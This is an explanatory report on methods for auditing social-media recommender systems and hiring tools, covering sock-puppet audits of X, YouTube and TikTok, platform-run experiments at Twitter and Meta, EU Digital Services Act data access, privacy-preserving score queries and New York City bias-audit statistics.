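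They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account spent equal time in the personalized For You feed and the chronological Following feed. They recorded over 200,000 exposures, meaning posts that appeared in an account's feed. The table shows the amplification they found. An asterisk marks a result that chance could explain.

| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
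|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, so it was not just giving people more of what they agreed with. The amplification percentages are relative, so a large one can mean a small change in the feed. Toxic posts were amplified the most but rose only from 3.9 to about 5.4 percent of the feed, while political posts rose from 38 to about 43 percent.

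Morosini and colleagues also tested whether X responds to a user's age, gender or location, apart from the user's behavior. Because real users who differ in age or gender also behave differently, the researchers gave 80 accounts the same persona and varied only the information available to X. Twenty accounts had a profile that matched the persona. Another 20 had a birth date from a different age group, 20 had a display name that suggested a different gender, and 20 connected from a different place. GPT-4o received the same description for all 80 accounts, so it applied the same tastes to each.

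On average across the 14 personas, changing the profile made little difference. Three profile changes and six measures of content gave 18 average effects to estimate. Two were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about one, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

However, effects that point in opposite directions for different personas would cancel out in these averages. When Morosini and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each persona, 26 of 252 were significant, about twice the 13 that chance would produce. For each of the six measures, a joint test also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. X therefore probably responds to profiles in ways that depend on the rest of the user's behaviour. But each group had only 20 accounts, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory, so it does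 not establish which personas X treated differently.

Any oddity in GPT-4o's choices affects all 80 accounts of a persona, so it should largely cancel out in the profile comparisons, but not in the amplification figures. The amplification figures also depend on a baseline that X helped to create, because GPT-4o chose which accounts to follow from X's own page of suggestions. All the accounts were new and ran around an election, so long-standing users in a quieter month might see something different.

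### Algorithm or user choice on YouTube

Two earlier audits of YouTube seem to have reached opposite conclusions. For *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues trained more than 100,000 puppets, each on 100 videos of one political leaning, from left to right. They recorded each puppet's homepage, then had the puppet follow "up next" recommendations from a fixed starting video.

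Haroon and colleagues scored a video's politics by looking at who had shared it on Twitter and which well-known partisans those people followed. The slant is (C − L) / (C + L), where C and L are the numbers of conservative and liberal partisans followed, so it runs from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). A video whose sharers followed 30 conservatives and 10 liberals would score 0.5. They found that YouTube's recommendations matched the sock puppets' leanings and became increasingly radical, especially for right-leaning puppets.

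Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues objected in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) that audits of this kind cannot show what the recommender caused. A puppet that follows every recommendation may see a lot of partisan content, but a real person with the same history might have chosen even more of it without recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues started from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. They selected 125 viewing histories, about three quarters of them from people whose news diet was mostly far-right, and had four bots watch the first 60 videos of each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage. On average,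 these three watched less partisan content than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. They concluded that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations if anything have a moderating effect.

Both results can be true because they use different baselines. Suppose a far-right viewer would choose 40 far-right videos out of the next 60, and someone who followed the recommendations would see 20. Haroon and colleagues' method would show that a third of the recommendations were far-right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method would show that following them halved the number of far-right videos the viewer watched.

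The disagreement is about what counts as a user's own choice. The real viewing histories in the counterfactual study already included videos people had found through recommendations. If YouTube had helped give someone a taste for far-right videos a year earlier, the method would count that taste as the user's own. The bots also picked from the recommendations by position or at random, whereas a partisan viewer would probably click the most partisan video in the list. The study is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 was not pushing heavy partisans beyond what they already watched, but it is much weaker evidence about how they became partisans.

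A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube adapts when a viewer's tastes change. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

Haroon and colleagues did not log their puppets in to YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did, because their tests suggested that YouTube personalizes recommendations differently for users without an account. This result conflicts with Chandio and colleagues' finding, and neither comparison was large enough to settle the question.

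### Studies of real users

In data donation, real users give researchers a record of what a platform showed them, often through a browser extension that saves each post, so researchers avoid the problem of imitating people. *Auditing the audits* used one such project, Horus, which collected more than 16.7 million views of posts on Twitter between October 2022 and January 2024. Europeans can also ask a platform for the data it holds about them and pass the file to researchers.

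Donated data can show how realistic sock puppets are. The Horus volunteers liked or reposted about one post in 150. Morosini and colleagues instructed their AI-driven accounts to act on at least one post in five, to give X enough data to learn from. Opening the replies counted as an action for these accounts, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but the accounts were still far more active than the volunteers.

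People who donate their data may differ from those who refuse. A researcher who only observes volunteers also cannot tell what they would have seen or done with a different feed.

As well as recording a feed, a browser extension can re-order it before the user sees it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that re-ordered X feeds this way, moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up or down. The change affected how users felt about the opposing party. This method isolates the effect of one kind of post without the platform's help. But it tests a ranking that the researchers designed, so it doesn't measure the effect of the platform's own algorithm.

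Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm in an experiment published in *Nature*. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to either the personalized or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

Among chronological-feed users, 25.2 percent of those switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed. The switched users' views on policy priorities and the war in Ukraine also became more conservative. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change measurably. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

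The accounts people followed may explain the difference. Users who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they later returned to the chronological feed. After the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched. Because the algorithm had changed the chronological feed too, an auditor who compared the two feeds afterwards would have missed part of its influence.

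About 600 to 800 participants in each survey also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the personalized feed, and posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common. More than a year later, Morosini and colleagues used sock puppets and found a similar figure, 23 percent, for right-leaning posts. Methods this different are unlikely to share the same errors, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

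The effects on attitudes are less certain. They come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study and who may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The study also relied on most participants to report whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

| Method | What the researchers control | Main weakness |
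|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | The profile, history and actions of each account | The accounts may not behave like people |
| Data donation | Nothing | Volunteers may be unusual, and there is no comparison feed |
| Extension that re-orders the feed | The order of the posts | It tests the researchers' ranking |
| Paid users assigned to a feed | Which of the platform's settings each person uses | The platform has to offer the setting, and people may not comply |

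Experiments run by the platforms themselves can be far larger, but they need the company's cooperation.

### How well the findings hold up

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok in January and February 2025, which took about nine person-months. The published code for one audit was incomplete, and the link to the code for the other no longer worked. TikTok had also changed, with about one item in four now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. The structure of its web pages changed several times during the project, which can break an audit's software. In *AuditAgent*, Su, Chen and colleagues propose AI-driven puppets that learn to use a site from a person's demonstration, partly to cope with such changes.

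Some of Mosnar and colleagues' findings reversed those of the original audits. The original audits found that following a creator influenced TikTok's recommendations most, and that watching more than 75 percent of a video added little. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching mattered most, and that playing a video four times had a strong effect. Feeds of identical accounts overlapped by 35 percent in the older audit and by 10 percent in the new one.

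A change in TikTok's algorithm could explain this, but so could the methods. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data that TikTok held about their accounts. The watch history was almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same happened to ordinary users who liked videos on the website instead of in the app. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received these signals, in which case the audit could not compare following with watching. Auditors who use their own accounts can make the same check before drawing conclusions.

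An auditor could also report either a huge effect of location or a moderate one, depending on how similarity was measured. With a strict measure of shared hashtags, feeds from different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as feeds from the same country. A looser measure counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag or part of one. With that measure, similarity was about 65 percent across countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States.

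Simulation can show how such choices affect an audit, because the researcher knows exactly how the simulated feed works. *Auditing the audits* varied how many accounts each puppet followed. When puppets followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked one. With realistic numbers of accounts, the ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, so the gap grew from 2 hours to 3.7 hours. Puppets that follow few accounts therefore understate how much ranking changes the feed, because the algorithm has fewer posts to choose from. Three quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150 accounts, while one earlier audit used puppets that followed fewer than 60.

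Testing with short sessions exaggerates how much ranking reduces the diversity of authors. The reduction was 40 percent in the top ten posts, but 30 percent when the simulated sessions had realistic lengths. The median session in the Horus data was 30 posts.

Across all simulated users, the ranked feed amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones, but within each political group it mostly amplified politicians the group already agreed with. The simulation ranked posts only by predicted likes and reposts and left out much of Twitter's real system, so it cannot show whether Twitter favoured the right. But it shows that a national average can suggest a political bias when the ranking only follows users' tastes, which is why Morosini and colleagues' separate figures for left- and right-leaning personas are more informative.

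### Practical and legal barriers

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, since bot farms use them to manipulate other users. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the audit and another 15 afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. To avoid detection on X, Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses, created accounts gradually and gave each one an internet address in the right city. Bot farms can use the same tricks, so a platform cannot easily exempt auditors' accounts from bans unless it knows which ones they are, and it could then treat those accounts differently.

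Fake accounts can also affect real people, for example by making a harmful post look popular. Morosini and colleagues' accounts never posted anything, and Mosnar and colleagues undid their likes and follows afterwards where they could.

The legal position is uncertain because automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal district court held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the main US computer-crime law. Morosini and colleagues cite the case as allowing researchers to use automated accounts, but the ruling is narrower, and a company can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

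Companies have blocked outside auditors and sued them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers donate the political advertisements they saw. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for reports criticizing the company. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit can be expensive enough to deter a university or a small charity.

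European researchers have more protection. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying systemic risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to provide this access. Mosnar and colleagues argue that the article also permits European researchers to break a platform's terms when they study these risks. But the article doesn't mention fake accounts, so a platform could dispute this reading. Access to public posts also doesn't reveal what the platform showed to whom, because a personalized feed is visible only to its user.

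## Testing a recommender system with the platform's own data

A platform can assign real users to different feeds at random, which outsiders can do only with settings the platform offers. Its logs record every post each user saw. It also knows when its engineers changed the algorithm, so it can tell whether data from two weeks come from the same system. Outside researchers have mostly depended on a company's goodwill to get these advantages. EU law now gives them a right to request non-public data, but no regulator had approved a request by mid-September 2026.

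### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it excluded a random 1 percent of its users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group with a sample of 4 percent of the other users. The control group had nearly 2 million daily active accounts. The audit was internal because the researchers worked for Twitter, one of them as a paid consultant.

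The researchers counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the user's screen for half a second. A party's reach was the number of users who saw at least one post by its politicians. Suppose 80,000 of 400,000 users with ranked feeds see a party's posts, and 10,000 of 100,000 users in the control group do. The party reaches 20 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, so its amplification is 20 / 10 − 1, or +100 percent.

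Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. Ranking amplified all the major parties, some by more than 200 percent. In six countries it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Britain the figures were 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

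When the researchers measured each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, with users split into two groups of equal size. Every politician reaches 100 users in the chronological group and 200 in the ranked group, an amplification of 100 percent. If one party's politicians reach different people in both groups, the party's reach doubles from 200 to 400. If the other party's politicians reach different people in the chronological group but the same 200 people in the ranked group, that party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero. The party figure is useful for studying how many voters hear from each side, while a politician who suspects unfair treatment would look at the individual figure.

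People in the control group had never had a ranked feed, so ranking had not influenced whom they followed, as it can in an outside audit. But they could still see posts shared by users with ranked feeds, so the two groups were not fully separate. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed over time in response to the experiment.

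Huszár and colleagues did not establish why the right gained more, but suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. Their results for American news depended on which ratings of the outlets' politics they used. With one set, ranking favoured the partisan right only marginally over the partisan left. With another, the partisan left got noticeably less amplification than the other categories.

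### Meta's 2020 election experiment

Twitter's study measured what people saw, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics to test whether a feed also changes what people think. In August 2020, the company placed invitations at the top of American users' feeds. Those who agreed could complete five surveys and share records of their activity. The team randomly moved some participants to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the usual algorithm. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

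People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of the feed, and those from the other side from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement over issues or hostility between the parties.

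A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, had a similar result. During the same election, Meta cut like-minded content by about a third for a group of Facebook users. The experiment involved 23,377 people, and the cut had no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance.

These results are good evidence that switching off the algorithm for three months did little to change people's politics. They are weaker evidence about what years of ranking had already done. In Gauthier and colleagues' later experiment on X, for example, switching the algorithm on changed some opinions but switching it off did not, and Meta tested only switching it off. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which affected what they passed on. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content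 on social media* adds that ranking can change what people write, because they learn which posts get attention. An experiment that changes the feeds of a small share of users cannot measure this effect.

Meta had a large part in designing the project, and its staff helped choose the questions and methods. The company said it could not restrict the findings. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the collaboration as its independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission", concluding that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

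### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break glass" measures, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that these changes altered the comparison group's feed partway through the experiment. Readers could therefore credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm with a reduction in misinformation that was partly due to temporary measures.

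Bagchi and colleagues tested this with a separate Meta dataset that recorded how often users viewed news articles. They sorted more than a thousand outlets by ratings of their factual reporting. After the election, untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24 percent. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

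In a rough calculation, the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59. If the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76). If they lowered it by that much only from election day, for 50 of the 90 days, it would have been about 68. The ordinary algorithm would then have shown 22 to 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less.

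The two percentages measure different things, so this range is only an illustration. Guess and colleagues classified posts by whether the people or pages behind them had repeatedly shared misinformation, while Bagchi and colleagues classified news outlets. The 24 percent also comes from a comparison over time, which cannot fully separate the effect of the new ranking from the effects of other events after the election. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge of false claims about the vote would have hidden part of the measures' effect.

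The public knows little about what the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write, which describes 12 of the 63. One measure demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, and Meta switched it off on 30 November. Others demoted low-quality news publishers, or demoted probable hate speech in proportion to the software's confidence that a post broke the rules. Meta ended several of these measures before the experiment finished and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

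Jackson reports that the researchers stand by their process and results, and say they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They did acknowledge in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a fair defence of the comparison itself, because random assignment still shows how the chronological feed differed from the feed Facebook was running at the time. But readers who had not heard of the 63 changes could not know how unusual that feed was, and Meta cited the research as evidence that its platforms have less political influence than many people assume.

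The same difficulty affects any experiment in which the platform controls the conditions. Researchers can register their plans in advance, as Guess and colleagues did, but platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm when it knows researchers are watching. Nothing suggests that Meta did this, and the election is enough to explain the measures, but outsiders could not have ruled it out from the published results.

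A dated list of ranking changes would let researchers analyse the periods before and after each change separately. It would be even better to include a third group whose ranking stays fixed for the whole study. In Meta's experiment, comparing that group with users on the current algorithm would have shown what the emergency measures did, and comparing it with the chronological group would have shown what the ordinary algorithm did. Only the platform can provide the list or the fixed group, and a platform that cooperates voluntarily can stop at any time. Jackson notes that Meta had no such partnership for the 2024 election.

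### A legal right to non-public data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request non-public data from very large platforms. Unlike the auditors that platforms hire under Article 37, these researchers choose their own question, but it must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them.

Article 40 creates two routes, which work very differently:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
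|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a university or other research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Examples | Public posts, comments and like counts | Records of what each user saw, results of feature tests, logs of algorithm changes |
| Record by late 2026 | Some access, many disputes and one fine | No approved request by mid-September |

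Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions for access to non-public data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must be able to protect the data, and show that they need the data they request and that their project addresses systemic risks in the EU. They must commit to publishing their results free of charge. They do not have to be based in the EU.

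The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Researchers apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own EU country or to the one in the country where the platform is established. The regulator in the platform's country always decides. It has 80 working days to refuse or to send the platform a formal request stating what data to provide, by when and how, and can take longer if it gives reasons. For most of the largest platforms, this regulator is Coimisiún na Meán, because their EU headquarters are in Ireland.

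The platform can then ask for changes on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would create serious security or confidentiality problems. Commercial interests can justify tighter safeguards but not an automatic refusal. If the platform disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline. Mediation can last at most 40 working days.

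The regulation lets researchers request data that outside audits lack. Its examples include each user's history of exposure and engagement, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests (experiments in which a platform tries a new feature on some of its users) and changelogs. With a changelog, Bagchi and colleagues would not have needed to infer the effect of Meta's measures from a drop in news views. The right covers only existing data, so researchers cannot make a platform run a new A/B test.

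The portal opened on 28 October 2025, and Goanta and Iamnitchi's team applied that day. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including user reports and internal guidelines for enforcing TikTok's rules. The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) explain in *If at first you don’t succeed* that it failed five of the seven conditions. It did not establish that the applicants worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It also fell short on independence from commercial interests, data security, why they needed the data and what they would publish.

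Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had applied before the regulators issued most of their guidance, and had prepared the application like a grant proposal, although it was a legal procedure with a far higher burden of proof. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. Researchers without such support often need data to win funding and need funding to pay for the work of applying for data, which *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) calls a vicious cycle.

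Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). An EU official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a keynote that regulators had still approved none. She also said that the catalogues in which platforms must describe their data are still superficial, so applicants have to guess what to ask for (Bruns, 2026, notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

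The delays so far come from the vetting, so they don't show how platforms will respond to an approved request. Strict vetting is reasonable because a person's viewing history can reveal their health, religion or sexuality. But an audit of how a feed handles election content is much less useful if the data arrive after the next election.

### Public data and the fine on X

Platforms themselves judge applications for public data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that they have refused some by reading the law narrowly, arguing that the proposed research did not exclusively concern systemic risks in the EU. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin lists stalled requests, inconsistent application forms and poor data among the problems of the first year.

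Even successful applicants may not be able to work freely. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a group that studies elections and online platforms, reports that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a closed environment, where it checks every script they run and lets them take out only aggregated results. Meta restricts exports in a similar way. The group considers these restrictions disproportionate for posts that anyone can read. Checking scripts also gives the platform advance notice of what an auditor is looking for.

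The Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. It found that X's terms of service barred eligible researchers from collecting this data independently, for example by scraping, and that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two grounds for the fine concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

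Researchers can also go to court to get access to a platform's data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to X's public data until 30 June, without a limit on volume, for research on the Hungarian elections.

### Published ranking code

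An auditor can learn from the code X has published for its main feed which actions the system tries to predict, what filters it applies and whether it contains an explicit rule that favours certain accounts. The auditor can also use the code to decide what to test. If the code shows that replies affect ranking, for instance, a sock-puppet audit can include accounts that reply often. Comparing successive releases gives a partial record of changes.

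But the published code leaves out the trained weights and the data, which determine most of what a machine-learning system does. Suppose the code ranks posts by the predicted chance of a reply. A model trained on one month's data might predict 3 percent for a post about a strike and 2 percent for one about football, while a model trained on the next month's data predicts the reverse. The order of the posts would change even though the code stayed the same. An auditor who reads the code would find no bias against posts about strikes in either month.

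Outsiders also cannot confirm that the company's servers run the code it published. An auditor who had the model's weights and a sample of real inputs could run the system and compare its rankings with feeds that users had donated. Without the weights and inputs, the published code is better evidence of what the engineers intended than of what users see.

### Querying relevance scores

In platform-supported auditing, the platform keeps its code and weights secret but lets an auditor query the model that predicts how relevant an item is to each user. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann proposed this method in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (2023). They had earlier audited job advertisements from outside the platforms for *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), which discusses how much such tests cost and how they depend on features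 the platforms built for advertisers.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform would show a post about an engineering course to men more than to women. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor gives the platform the post and two lists of real users, 1,000 men and 1,000 women.
2. The platform's model calculates a relevance score for each user, as it would when building their feeds, but nobody has to be shown the post.
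3. The platform summarises the scores for each group and adds random noise, so that the answer reveals almost nothing about any one person.
4. The auditor compares the groups using a fairness measure chosen in advance.

The noise in the third step follows a method called differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is set beforehand. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the platform can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a standard deviation of √2 / ε.

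Suppose 300 of the men and 240 of the women score high enough to see the post, a gap of 6 percentage points. With ε at 0.5, the standard deviation of the noise is about 3 people in each count, so the platform might return 302 and 237. This adds an error of about 0.4 points to the gap. Sampling error is already about 2 points, so the noise makes the auditor's estimate only slightly less precise.

Accuracy falls as the auditor asks more questions. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), which recommends differential privacy for researchers' queries, describes a fixed ε budget for each researcher. If the auditor divides the same budget of 0.5 among ten posts, each count gets ten times as much noise, and the error in the gap rises to about 4 points. A gap of 6 points would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The noise affects small groups most, because an error of 3 people is trivial among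 1,000 users but could hide a large difference among 20. For one fairness measure, Imana and colleagues calculated that privacy typically requires a sample about four times as large, and at most 6.34 times as large, which a platform with millions of users can supply.

This method tests the model on real people's histories, which sock puppets can only imitate, and it separates the model's predictions from what users later choose to click. But relevance scores would not reveal a bias in how the system selects candidate items or adjusts the final list. The auditor also needs to know which users are men and women, and data on more sensitive traits such as ethnicity is harder to obtain.

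The platform still calculates every score the auditor receives. An auditor could compare these scores with exposure records obtained under Article 40 to check whether posts with higher scores appeared more often in users' feeds. If they did not, either another part of the system overrode the model or the platform supplied scores it did not use.

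## Bias audits in hiring, welfare and advertising

Even with complete and honest records, an auditor can mistake luck for bias. The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 20 percent of 500 men and 14 percent of 500 women. To find out whether chance could explain the gap of 6 percentage points, the auditor calculates its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary from one sample of applicants to the next:

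standard error = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 500) = 0.024, or 2.4 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap, from about 1.4 to 10.6 points. It excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With the same rates among 100 men and 100 women, the interval would run from −4.4 to 16.4 points, so the tool might even favour women.

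| People per group | 95% interval for the gap | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.4 to 16.4 points | 0.37 to 1.31 |
| 500 | 1.4 to 10.6 points | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 to 7.5 points | 0.64 to 0.76 |

With 500 people per group, the auditor can conclude that the tool selects women less often, but not that the true impact ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Showing that requires a larger sample, and halving the width of the confidence interval for the gap requires four times as many people.

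### Small and intersectional groups

Samples shrink quickly when an auditor looks at intersectional groups, such as Black women or Asian men. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives a worked example in which 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selects seven of them, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

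A small group causes more trouble when it has the highest rate, because every other group's ratio depends on that rate. Another of the city's examples includes a group of four men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the group's rate would have risen from 75 to 100 percent. In the same example, 12 of 16 Hispanic men scored above the median, and their ratio would then have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75 with no change in their own scores.

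Comparing many groups also makes low ratios more likely. Suppose a tool selects 20 percent of people, regardless of sex or race, and an auditor tests it on 14 intersectional groups of 100 people each. By chance alone, the highest selection rate will typically be about 27 percent and the lowest about 13 percent, a ratio of about one half. An unbiased tool would therefore fail the four-fifths rule in most audits of this kind.

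An auditor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss a serious bias against 17 people as chance. Auditors can collect data over a longer period, or report a confidence interval beside each ratio so that readers can see which ratios are too imprecise to rely on.

### Choosing which applicants to test

An auditor who can query the tool can get a larger sample by running more queries. At selection rates near 20 percent, measuring the gap between two groups to within 2 points takes about 3,100 applicants from each group. For 14 groups, that is about 43,000 queries.

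Adaptive querying reduces the number of queries an auditor needs by using each answer to choose the next query. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 applicants with known test scores and knows that a tool selects everyone who scores above some cut-off, but doesn't know the cut-off. Submitting the applicant with the middle score reveals which half contains the cut-off. By repeating this on the remaining half each time, the auditor can work out the tool's decision for all 1,000 applicants with about ten queries.

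Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extend this idea to any number of groups. The auditor starts with a list of rules the tool might follow, then repeats three steps:

1. Draw one applicant from each group at random, and work out how each remaining rule would treat them.
2. If the rules all predict the same differences between the applicants' outcomes, skip the query, because the answer would add nothing.
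3. Otherwise, submit the applicants together. The company reports only the differences, for example that the tool selected the man and not the woman, and the auditor discards every rule that predicted something else.

Finally, the auditor picks any surviving rule and uses it to estimate the largest gap between two groups. With random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many queries. Ajarra and Basu prove that, for simple enough families of rules, their method needs only a fixed number of extra queries each time the error halves.

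They tested the method on classifiers trained on data about criminal defendants, borrowers and students. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than those from random sampling. Reconstructing the whole model could be even more accurate when the auditor's list of possible models included the right one, but it revealed more of the company's model.

The savings depend on that list, and a commercial hiring tool may follow a rule that the auditor never thought to include. Adaptive querying also can't make up for a small sample. Even if an auditor knows exactly how a tool treats the 17 women in the city's example, those women may not resemble the next 17 who apply. And adaptive querying doesn't help with an audit based on past decisions, which New York City normally requires, because the auditor doesn't query the tool.

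### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people.

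For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

The share of each group that scores above the median can be a poor guide to who gets hired. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them are men, the ratio of women to men interviewed is 20 / 80, or 0.25.

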